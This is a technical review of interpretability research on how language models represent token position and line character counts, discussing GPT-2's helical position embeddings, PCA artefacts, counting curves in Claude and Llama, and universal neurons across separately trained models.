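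The original position vectors still matter at a coarser scale. Averaging them in groups of ten made little difference to most heads, but Yedidia noted that it mattered for two heads in the first layer. The group sizes at which performance broke down give a rough idea of the precision GPT-2 needs. At 0.7 degrees per token, averaging in groups of 20 moves a position by at most 7 degrees along the curve, groups of 50 by up to 17 and groups of 100 by up to 35. GPT-2 thus seems to need the original helix to locate a token to within a few dozen places, while attention supplies the exact order.

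### Could PCA have produced the helix?

A sceptic can object that smooth curves turn up in PCA whether or not they mean anything. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied paths in which every step is random. They proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, PCA turns the path into regular waves. After n steps, the k-th component is proportional to

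cos(πkt/n)

and accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that two oscillations at right angles trace together. *The purposeful drunkard* warns interpretability researchers about such plots, in which an aimless walk seems to have a destination. Its author had earlier mistaken a similar picture for a hidden bias in a sampling procedure.

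The same thing happens in other fields. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Maxwell Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", which shows that PCA produces wave-like components from signals that are merely smooth, or from copies of one signal shifted in time. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) describes a related problem in economics, where a few components can account for nearly all the variation in drifting data that have no common factors.

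For a random walk, the formula gives the first three components 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, or 83% together. The figure for the smallest GPT-2 is about 90%. The high share of variance in three dimensions is weak evidence for a special arrangement, because the difference is only seven percentage points and the proof does not cover GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions for 1,024 positions. Near-constant vector lengths are not conclusive either, since Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a high-dimensional random walk with a pull towards the origin ends up wandering at a fixed distance from it.

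The shape of the curve is harder to explain as the product of a random walk. The three largest principal components of a random walk complete half a wave, one wave and one and a half waves. Plotted against each other, the first two trace a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A helix needs two components of similar size with the same period, a quarter of a cycle apart. In a random walk, a wave with two full cycles, like GPT-2's, would be only the fourth component and have less than 4% of the variance. No other component would have the same period.

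PCA cannot have created the waves in GPT-2, because they also appear in single columns of the position matrix and in the similarity between rows. Onatski and Wang recommend repeating the analysis on the differences between successive values, which would distinguish a helix from a random walk more clearly. The steps of a random walk are pure noise, while the steps along a helix trace a circle. GPT-2's columns consist of long, nearly straight pieces, so their successive steps tend to be similar, unlike those of a random walk.

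### Regularity without a purpose

A pattern in a model's weights can be real without serving a particular computation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from word vectors, using simple models that learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If that frequency depends only on the distance between two words on some scale, such as the number of months between "April" and "June", the learned vectors vary as sines and cosines along the scale. The months form a circle, and historical years form an open, rippled curve. These models have no attention heads that could use a rotation, so the circle cannot have formed because rotations are useful.

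Karkada and colleagues also recovered the circle after removing the statistics on how often months occur together, because many other words carry information about the season. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

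Unlike words, positions have no co-occurrence counts. But if the relations between tokens depend mainly on the distance between them, training might impose a similar symmetry on the position vectors. That would explain why the vectors contain waves, but not by itself why the helix makes two turns. Karkada and colleagues derive waves of different periods for a scale with two ends and a similarity that declines exponentially with distance, and the slowest wave is the strongest. A dominant pair of waves with a period of 512 would require the similarity itself to oscillate, and the theory doesn't explain why it would do so for positions.

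Luo and Love ask whether the oscillations they found in learned position vectors are "beneficial or artifacts". They suggest that periodicity may help a model distinguish distant positions, but also that GPT-2's exaggerated waves may be a flaw of training. They doubt that the waves reflect a hierarchy in the text, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models. Most of the OPT models they examined have no clear periodic pattern, which is evidence against the idea that a model needs a helix to attend to nearby tokens.

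The helix in GPT-2 is a real regularity that training produced and attention can use, but this does not show that it arose because it allows rotations. The averaging experiment kept the overall shape of the curve, so it cannot show that GPT-2 would have done worse with another smooth curve. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with different fixed curves, matched for length and for the spacing between neighbours, and compare their predictions.

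## Does position trace a curve in later layers and newer models?

GPT-2 adds its position vectors only once, before the first layer. Yedidia found that the position information in the residual stream already forms a different helix by layer 2. Many newer models have no position vectors. To look for a curve in later layers or in these newer models, researchers need a way to separate position from everything else in the stream.

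### Averaging out the words

Song and Zhong do this by averaging, in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. For a given layer, let h_{c,t} be the vector at position t of text c. They write it as

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part, pos_t, is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ. The context part, ctx_c, is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ, and mostly reflects the text's topic. The remainder, resid_{c,t}, is what is specific to one token in one text. The 37th token may be "bridge" in one text and "of" in the next, so averaging over enough texts removes the effect of individual words and keeps what all 37th positions have in common.

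Averaging over 6,400 texts shrinks the differences between texts by a factor of 80. Song and Zhong left out the first token because the large share of attention it receives distorts the results.

Song and Zhong estimated that about eleven directions of GPT-2's position part stand out from noise, averaged over the layers, but most of the variation lies in fewer directions. The stable rank divides the total variation by the variation along the strongest direction, so it is 1 for a straight line and 2 for a circle. In GPT-2 it is 2.05 at the input and between 1.88 and 1.96 from layer 1 to layer 9. Song and Zhong used only the first 512 positions, which cover one turn of the original helix, so the helix would produce a value near 2.

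Song and Zhong also divided the strength of the position part's strongest direction by that of the whole stream's strongest direction. In GPT-2 this ratio stays above 0.97 up to layer 8, so position is the largest single source of variation in those layers. The ratio then falls to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 after the last layer. They suggest that the model no longer needs position there because the next step is prediction.

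Their results on web text differ by model:

| Model | How position enters | Directions above noise | Stable rank after the input | Strength of position relative to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | Added vectors | 11.4 | 1.5 to 2.2 | 0.84 |
| BERT | Added vectors | 12.5 | 7.6, falling to about 2 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 10.2 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary encoding | 9.4 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.14 |

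Song and Zhong describe the position part of these models as low-dimensional, continuous and often spiral. In Llama 2, however, the position part's stable rank stays below 1.06 until the final layer, so a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation and any curve is slight. Position is also less separate from context in Llama 2. The average similarity between the two parts is 0.19 to 0.32, compared with 0.05 in GPT-2, where they are almost perpendicular, and about 0.1 for random vectors, according to Song and Zhong.

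To measure smoothness, Song and Zhong computed the cosine similarity between every pair of position parts and broke the grid down into waves. In GPT-2, the three slowest waves in each direction account for 95.4% of the pattern and the ten slowest for 99.7%. They proved that this follows from smoothness alone, because a few slow waves are enough to approximate the grid if similarity changes gradually from one position to the next. The spiral therefore calls for the same caution as the smooth curves that PCA finds in random walks, since it shows little more than that neighbouring positions have similar vectors.

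The smoothness depends on the model's training data. The curve persisted when Song and Zhong fed BLOOM random tokens, but a small transformer they trained only on addition problems had a visibly broken pattern, and the ten slowest waves explained only about half of it.

GPT-2's original position vectors also don't fully explain the curve in later layers. On random tokens, the average length of the residual stream's vectors grew elevenfold between the input and layer 1, so the original position vectors are too short by comparison to account for such a strong position component. The vectors at the input also had almost no similarity to those at any later layer.

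The decomposition also helps explain attention. An attention score is a product of two vectors, so it splits into four terms, one of which multiplies the position part of one vector by the position part of the other. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, this term is highest for the current token at over 80% of positions. Because the curve is smooth, nearby tokens score almost as high, so the head attends locally.

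### The same plots for GPT-2 and Llama

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, averaged over both texts and middle layers, then plotted six principal components in pairs. They say they used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, but the 12 layers they describe match the smallest version. GPT-2's positions formed a clear pattern in all fifteen plots. In LLaMa-7B, the early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of later ones, and the plots of the lower-variance components showed only a cloud.

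Ning and colleagues could not tell whether rotary encoding produced the tail. The tail might instead arise because attention outputs become more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows. They also found that in LLaMa, almost any token gets an exceptionally long vector when it comes first, so the model must have some way of detecting the start of a text.

### How a rotary model can hold position

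Rotary encoding itself adds nothing to the residual stream. But the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, can still reveal absolute position, much as it lets GPT-2's heads recover the order of tokens.

A simple case shows how this leaves a trace. Suppose that every text opens with the same start marker, from which a head reads the vector f, and that it reads m on average from all other tokens. If the head spreads its attention evenly, then at the t-th token it writes, on average,

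m + (f − m)/t

This output moves toward m along a straight line, in ever smaller steps. It is halfway there at the second token and 99% of the way there by the hundredth. A plot would show a long tail ending in a cloud, and the output's stable rank would be 1, much as in the Llama models.

Token order also shows up within a single text, because the averages at neighbouring positions cover almost the same tokens. If the tokens' vectors are unrelated, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions s and t is √(s/t) for s < t, which is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101 but only 0.5 for 100 and 400. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy) reports that vectors at nearby positions are more alike than those at distant positions in models with a causal mask and no position encoding. The pattern can appear even before training,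 when the weights are random.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position affects attention in rotary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They predicted attention from the distance between tokens, then added the tokens' absolute positions and recorded how much the prediction improved. Absolute position explained at most an additional 5% of the variance for any head in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. The improvement came overwhelmingly from the first five tokens, and little remained beyond the first 25.

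After the causal mask was removed, between 9% and 35% of the effect remained. The researchers attribute this remainder to position information in the residual stream, which starts from the first token. That token attends only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on its own identity, and a fixed start marker provides the same reference point in every text. Replacing the marker's embedding removed 40% of the remainder among the earliest tokens. The split between the two causes is approximate because the models were never trained without a mask, and removing it may change their behavior in other ways.

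This reference point is tied to a token, whereas GPT-2's is tied to a position vector. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start marker to position 8 in Llama and Mistral, the attention sink moved with it.

The position signal is much weaker in models that read in both directions, which have no causal mask. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* trained probes, small models that predict a variable from the stream, to recover token position from versions of one such model. With rotary encoding, the best probe explained 32% of the variance in position, compared with 99% in the early layers of a version with added position vectors. Absolute position can still develop without a mask, though. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) finds that image models with rotary encoding build it up through attention, layer by layer, and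 anchor it at the edge of the image.

### Removing the position part

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, used nearly the same averaging as Song and Zhong but also tested what happens without the position part. They continued training a small model, TinyLlama, in versions with rotary encoding, ALiBi and no position encoding, and averaged over 32,000 texts. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct position parts. By the seventh layer, the position parts were spread evenly over all 2,048 positions.

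That looks more orderly than the cloud that Ning and colleagues found in LLaMa, and sample size may explain some of the difference. They averaged over 64 texts, which leaves one-eighth of the variation between texts. Averaging over 32,000 leaves less than a hundredth, so a faint curve is more likely to show.

The rotary model's earliest tokens supply the position signal for the rest of the text. When Dong and colleagues removed the position part of the first four tokens from the model's attention, perplexity rose from 6.06 to over 1,000, and the position parts of later tokens lost most of their resemblance to the originals. Removing the position part of tokens 4 to 256 raised perplexity only to 6.11.

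The figure of 1,000 overstates how much the model depends on this signal, though. Removing the position part together with the overall average μ raised perplexity only to 12.28. Much of the damage from removing the position part alone therefore probably came from the unusual vectors this left behind.

In the version without position encoding, Dong and colleagues also replaced the position parts in certain layers with interpolated ones, stretching the curve over a longer text. The model could then handle texts longer than its trained context without further training. Points between two trained positions apparently work as positions too, which is some evidence that the model uses the curve as a continuous scale.

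*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) reports a seemingly contrary result from a model with both added position vectors and rotary encoding. Up to layer 2, removing the position vectors hurt accuracy more than removing random vectors of the same length, but after that the difference vanished. The paper concludes that rotary encoding suppresses position in the stream and shifts it into the attention weights. But the experiment removed only the original vectors, so it would not have detected any position information that attention had written back into the stream in other directions, as it does in TinyLlama.

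Gibson suggests that models could also form "emergent positional embeddings" for the number of the current sentence or paragraph, and expects them to keep a nearly constant length for the same reason as GPT-2's position vectors. Gibson gives no measurements of these, but other researchers have closely studied a related signal, the number of characters since the last line break.

### Counting characters in Claude

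Emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of limited width. Predicting where a line will break requires a count of the characters already in it, but a model's input consists of tokens of varying length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each character count.

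The 150 averages lie along a curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. The curve resembles a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

In a dictionary of ten million latents, the researchers found ten that follow the character count. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. For most counts two latents are active at once, so on wrapped text each of the ten is active roughly a fifth of the time, even though the count always has a value. Together the ten latents reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks.

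Along this curve, similarity falls below zero with distance and then rises again, as it does for GPT-2's position vectors. Gurnee and colleagues argue that each count would ideally resemble only its neighbours, but that this takes many dimensions, and squeezing the pattern into a few produces these ripples. They also found ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. This could explain periodic similarity without assuming that attention needs rotations. They cite GPT-2's helix as an early example of the pattern, but they did not try to reproduce its two turns in the simulation.

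Claude's attention heads do use rotations, however. Newline tokens carry the line's width on a second curve. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and for the same width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain heads, called boundary heads, multiply the two curves by query and key matrices that rotate one curve relative to the other. Each count then lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. The same weights work for every width. Readers of Yedidia's post had proposed this kind of mechanism for GPT-2's helix, and Claude uses it for a different variable.

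A single boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so its output is ambiguous. Claude sums the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which separates all the relevant values. The remaining space and the length of the predicted next word then lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

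The count also comes from several heads. Each of the five main heads in the first layer writes along a nearly straight line, and only their sum is curved. They use the last newline as an anchor, estimate the count from the number of tokens since it at an average of about four characters each, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. When the researchers removed the count's subspace at one early layer, the loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. Removing a subspace can be misleading if unrelated features share it, but they argue this is less likely here because the subspace is densely active and so poorly suited to superposition. In the second test, they took a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters and replaced the average vector for that count with the average for other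 counts. Changing the vector only within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether Claude predicted a line break.

The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to interfere with the model's prediction. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

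### The character curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights. At the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe explained 79% of the variance in the character count, and three components captured 97% of the variance of the averages. In GPT-2, the probe explained 36%. The GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20% of line breaks correctly, compared with 64% for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. T-Tech points to the training data to explain this gap. Size cannot explain it, since the largest GPT-2 is several times bigger than the Pythia model.

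T-Tech also reports that the first two components rotate steadily, with a period of about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, close to the line width of 150. This is weak evidence for a helix, because Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula implies that the first two components of a 150-step random walk would also circle the origin steadily, and the same fit would give a period of about 185.

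Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the shape in Llama-3.1-8B more directly. At layer 5, three components captured 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Removing these directions greatly increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random directions had little effect.

They then compared the model with an ideal helix, in which count v lies at

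(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T)

with T as the period. This shape accounted for 69% of the variance across individual tokens. The original model missed the correct place for a line break by 13.5 characters on average. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned it in two ways, training small additional matrices while its own weights stayed fixed:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error in characters | Fit to the ideal helix |
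|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned to predict line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned only towards the ideal helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Pulling the representation towards a helix nearly halved the error, although the training gave the model no feedback on its predictions. But a cleaner helix does not explain the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied the helix coordinates from either fine-tuned model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. The fine-tuned version with the lowest error had also barely moved towards the ideal shape. The training must have changed something else that matters more.

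Another way to test a curve is to move a representation along it and watch the output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) did this in Llama-3.1-8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Moving along the curve from one weekday to another shifted the model's answer smoothly through the days between, whereas moving in a straight line between the same endpoints made the answer jump. The paper's language tasks did not include token position or character count.

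### Two different variables

Token position counts tokens from the start of the context, while the character count restarts at each line break, so the 900th token of a text may be three characters into its line. A model can represent one much more clearly than the other. GPT-2 has a pronounced curve for token position and a poor one for character count. Llama-3.1-8B has a clear curve for character count, but the curve for token position is faint in the earlier Llama models that researchers have examined.

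The causal evidence is stronger for character count than for token position. Changing the count within the curve's subspace changes where Claude breaks lines, and removing that subspace impairs line-breaking in both Claude and Llama. For token position, experiments on TinyLlama show that the position part matters, and Yedidia's experiments show that GPT-2's early heads rely on the helix at layer 2. Song and Zhong described a spiral in GPT-2's later layers but did not test how altering it would change the model's predictions.

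## Which neurons recur across separately trained models, and are they dense?

A curve in the residual stream affects a model's predictions only if some component reads it. Attention heads and certain MLP neurons both do. These neurons are active in some parts of the context and inactive in others, almost regardless of the text. A neuron like this found in only one model could be an accident of that training run. In their 2024 study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that recur across models trained from different random weights. They expected these universal neurons to be easier to interpret than the rest.

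### Matching neurons across five models

Stanford researchers trained five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models on the same data from different random seeds. Gurnee and colleagues ran these models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text and code. They computed the Pearson correlation ρ_ij between the activations of each neuron i in the first model and each neuron j in another model m of the same size. The correlation is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall in proportion. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two medium models requires nearly ten billion correlations.

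Among so many candidates, a neuron may find a good match simply because the two models carry similar information in the same layer. To allow for this, the researchers multiplied each layer's activations in the second copy by a random matrix, which roughly rotates them, and looked for the best match among the resulting mixtures. If single neurons had no special role, mixtures would match just as well. The excess correlation of neuron i is

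ϱ_i = (1/4) Σ_m ( max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij )

where m runs over the four other copies and ρ̄_ij is the correlation with a mixture. They call a neuron universal if this exceeds 0.5, though they say that no principle dictates the threshold.

Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium pass, about 1.3% of the total (given as 1.23% in the paper). The share is 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small open model with rotary encoding, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A universal neuron usually has a counterpart in all four copies, since its best and worst matches among them differ by only 0.105 on average. The counterparts also tend to lie at a similar depth.

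These percentages count matching neurons, so they don't measure how much the models have in common. Two models could represent the same feature along a direction that involves hundreds of neurons, even if none of those neurons has a counterpart in the other model.

### Other checkpoints and larger models

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training, using 5 million tokens. They found that 4.74% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through, 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% at three quarters. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. These shares are not directly comparable with the 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models separately, not to the average over four.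 At the last checkpoint, lowering the threshold to 0.4 raised the share to 11.33%, and raising it to 0.6 cut the share to 2.41%.

GPT-2 medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, which led Gurnee and colleagues to suggest that universality declines with size. Size cannot be the only cause, because Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons.

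Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested how model size affects the number of shared neurons, using models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the fraction of neurons that are shared falls by about 60%.

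They also compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed:

| Pythia model | Neurons | Shared neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3,072 | 517 | 17% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 13% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5% |

The shares are higher than those of Gurnee and colleagues because a mutual best match needs no minimum correlation. Few of the matches are due to chance, since only 20 to 100 remained when Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the same text. The decline with model size also holds when all the models have seen the same amount of text, and it was stable from about 50 billion training tokens onwards.

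Both groups tested whether shared neurons matter more than others. When Dravid and colleagues set 2,672 shared neurons in Pythia-160M to zero, prediction error rose much more than when they removed the same number of other neurons from the same layers. Nandan and colleagues report a similar contrast, but say that ablating all the non-universal neurons hardly changed the predictions. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 works almost normally without about 94% of its MLP neurons. They presumably ablated a much smaller control group, which makes their comparison hard to interpret.

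### What universal neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labelled every token, for instance by whether it contained a digit, and measured how much of a neuron's variance the label explained. The neurons fell into a few families:

| Family | When the neuron is active | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|
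| Single token | The current token is a particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Letter | The token is a particular letter or, more weakly, begins with it | A subclass of the single-token family |
| Previous token | The token before has some property, such as containing a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token lies in a certain part of the context | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | The word is, for example, a plural or a negation | Spread over the network |
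| Topic | The text concerns, for example, medicine or Japan | Not reported |

The universal neurons include letter neurons for 18 of the 26 letters and 105 neurons that respond to the start-of-text token. Many universal neurons have near duplicates in the same model. Few of these duplicates have almost identical weights, so they may behave alike on common inputs but differently on rare ones.

In the later layers, nearly all universal neurons raise or lower the logits of a coherent set of tokens. One neuron, for example, raises the logits of the years from 1700 to 2050. Neurons that lower logits are most common at the very end of the network, and they are active more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. The researchers suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain, thereby correcting predictions that are too confident.

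*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also uses weights instead of activations to identify neurons that switch attention heads off. These neurons increase a head's attention to the start marker, which leaves less for other tokens. Attending to the marker adds little to the residual stream. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the marker's contribution is a vector 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that gives the marker 90% of its attention therefore writes only about a tenth as much as it otherwise would.

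A neuron in an earlier layer can cause this by adding a vector that makes the head's query match the marker's key. To find candidates, the researchers computed

h = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k

where w_out is the neuron's output vector scaled to length one, W_Q the head's query matrix and k the marker's key. A high score means that activating the neuron should draw the head's attention to the marker. They tested the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 by deleting its contribution from that head's input and nowhere else. The head then attended less to the marker and wrote a longer vector. Other neurons have strongly negative scores and switch heads on.

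### Neurons that track position

The search for position neurons follows a method from *Neurons in Large Language Models*, in which Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. While looking for neurons that are never active, they found some that were active only on the first few tokens of a text.

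To find others, they measured the mutual information between a neuron's state and the token's position, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They used encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code, in texts that filled the whole context of T = 2,048 tokens. If f_t is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position t, and f is its average over all positions, then

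I = (1/T) Σ_t [ f_t log(f_t / f) + (1 − f_t) log((1 − f_t) / (1 − f)) ]

They selected neurons with I above 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron active on 30% of tokens in the first half of the context and 70% in the second scores 0.08 and passes, while one active on 40% and 60% scores 0.02 and fails. A neuron active at exactly the same tenth of positions in every text scores 0.33. A neuron that is equally likely to be active at every position scores zero, even if it is active on every token.

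Some of the selected neurons switch on and off repeatedly along the context. Others switch once, so they are active only before or only after a certain point. Weaker ones are always active, or never active, in just one part of the context, and some only activate more or less often depending on position.

The geometry of the position curve can explain the first two patterns. A ReLU neuron is active when w · x + b is positive, that is, when the residual stream vector x lies on one side of a flat boundary. If x moves along a straight line as position changes, it crosses the boundary at most once, so the neuron switches on or off at most once. A helical path can cross the boundary many times.

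This fits what Voita and colleagues found when they trained a 125-million-parameter model without position vectors. It still developed many strong position neurons, but none that switched repeatedly. In such a model, a head that spreads its attention evenly can produce a position signal that moves along a straight line, as in rotary models. The version with position vectors developed repeatedly switching neurons only late in training, after 150,000 batches but before 300,000.

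Neurons can reveal structure that average similarities miss, as in OPT-125M. Luo and Love saw no clear periodic pattern in the model's position vectors, but its second layer has ten neurons that switch on and off repeatedly across positions. Their active ranges are shifted copies of one another, and all ten are needed to cover every position. Either the position vectors bend in a way that the averages hide, or earlier parts of the network add the bend.

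Larger models track position less precisely. In OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, the most common position neurons switch on and off repeatedly, but larger models have none of these. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons that are fixed in only one part of the context also replace those that switch cleanly once. The larger models have the same type of position vectors as the smaller ones, so Voita and colleagues suggest that stronger models rely less on absolute position.

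Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 and found a similar variety of patterns, mostly in layers 0 to 2. They plotted twenty universal position neurons from GPT-2 small.

Position neurons in two models can match even if they switch on and off at different positions. Suppose two models each divide the context into ten equal ranges, with one neuron per range, but place the borders independently. A neuron's best match then covers three quarters of its range on average, which gives a correlation of about 0.72 before subtracting the baseline. Two models could therefore appear to share position neurons just because each has enough of them to cover the context.

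### Why have neurons for position at all?

GPT-2 seems not to need position neurons. If a neuron's activation a(t) depends only on position, it adds the vector a(t)w_out to the residual stream at position t. Training could have added the same vector to row t of the position embedding matrix and left the neuron free for something else. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the signal would then also vary less from text to text.

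Single-token neurons raise the same puzzle, since their output could be part of the token's own vector. The researchers suggest that these neurons give the token vectors more capacity. That explanation works less well for position. GPT-2 also uses its token vectors to compute the final scores, which limits what they can store, but each position vector has 768 entries that serve no other purpose.

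One reason may be that a position vector is present from the start, so it affects the first attention layer and takes up some of the length that normalisation allows, while a neuron's output appears only after that layer. Position neurons may also do more than signal position. The OPT test records only whether a neuron is active, so how strongly it activates could still depend on the token. Such a neuron would pass on information about the text in one part of the context and block it elsewhere, which no fixed position vector can do. Comparing a neuron's activation on different tokens at the same position would show whether this happens.

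### Universal neurons are mostly sparse

The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found have large negative biases, which make them less active than others in the same layer and keep them inactive most of the time. Their inputs to the activation function are usually negative and occasionally very positive, so the distribution has high skew (lopsidedness) and high kurtosis (a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare extremes). Inputs to the other neurons' activation functions have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution.

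Later work also suggests that neurons shared across models tend to be selective. Dravid and colleagues found that the average kurtosis of shared neurons in Pythia rises with model size, while the average for other neurons stays close to that of a normal distribution. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that more selective neurons have closer matches across GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, though the relationship is weaker than in image models. Its test inputs were single words, so it provides no evidence about position neurons.

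Researchers often read high kurtosis as a sign that a neuron represents one clean feature, but the measure also rewards rarity. A value that is on with probability p and off otherwise has kurtosis

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

An on-off neuron has a kurtosis of 98 if it is active on 1% of tokens, 8 if it is active on 10% and 1 if it is active on 50%. Its kurtosis falls below 3, the value for Gaussian noise, when it is active on between about 21% and 79% of tokens. A neuron that perfectly marked the second half of the context would therefore look less selective than noise, so kurtosis cannot show whether dense neurons represent clean features.

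The matching procedure does not require universal neurons to fire rarely. In Dravid and colleagues' theory, each neuron contains a shared feature plus a mixture of others that differs from model to model. If the shared feature accounts for the same proportion of the variance in both neurons, their correlation equals that proportion. The correlation therefore depends on how far the shared feature dominates each neuron, and the theory predicts that important features, including frequent ones, get the neurons least mixed with other features.

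Yet the most active neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M do not recur across separately trained models, and their excess correlations are small. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons with a very high activation frequency have nearly opposite input and output weights, with cosine similarities down to about −0.8. Such a neuron subtracts some of the direction it detects in the residual stream. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. The researchers say they do not fully understand the relationship between activation frequency and the weights' cosine similarity.

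The activation function may explain this. A GELU neuron whose input is nearly always large and positive is almost linear. The combined output of a group of such neurons is roughly W_out W_in x plus a constant, and rotating the group leaves that product the same, so training would not favor one set of neurons over another. Two models could therefore remove the same information from the residual stream with neurons that don't match individually. This may not explain every frequently active neuron, because activation frequency counts any input above zero, including small ones for which GELU is far from linear. Comparing whole groups of these neurons across models would test the explanation.

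Neurons with opposed input and output weights can be sparse. Voita and colleagues found OPT neurons that respond to only one to five tokens, and over 80% of them write a vector that points away from the tokens that activate them. The location of neurons with opposed weights also differs between architectures. In GPT-2, they are mostly in the early layers. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examined 12 newer models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose gated neurons multiply two readings of the residual stream. In all 12, the median similarity between input and output weights is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones. Gerstner and Schütze did not measure how often the neurons were active, so the link between opposed weights and frequency may not hold in these models.

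Recurrence and density therefore need separate evidence, even for neurons that track a variable present on every token. Some position neurons are clearly dense. In OPT-125M, ten of them together cover the context, so on average each must be active on at least a tenth of positions. A neuron that is active everywhere after position 500 covers three quarters of a 2,048-token context. The mutual-information test also excludes neurons that are very rarely active, because a neuron's score cannot exceed the entropy of its on-off state. To score 0.05, a neuron must be active on at least about 0.9% of tokens.

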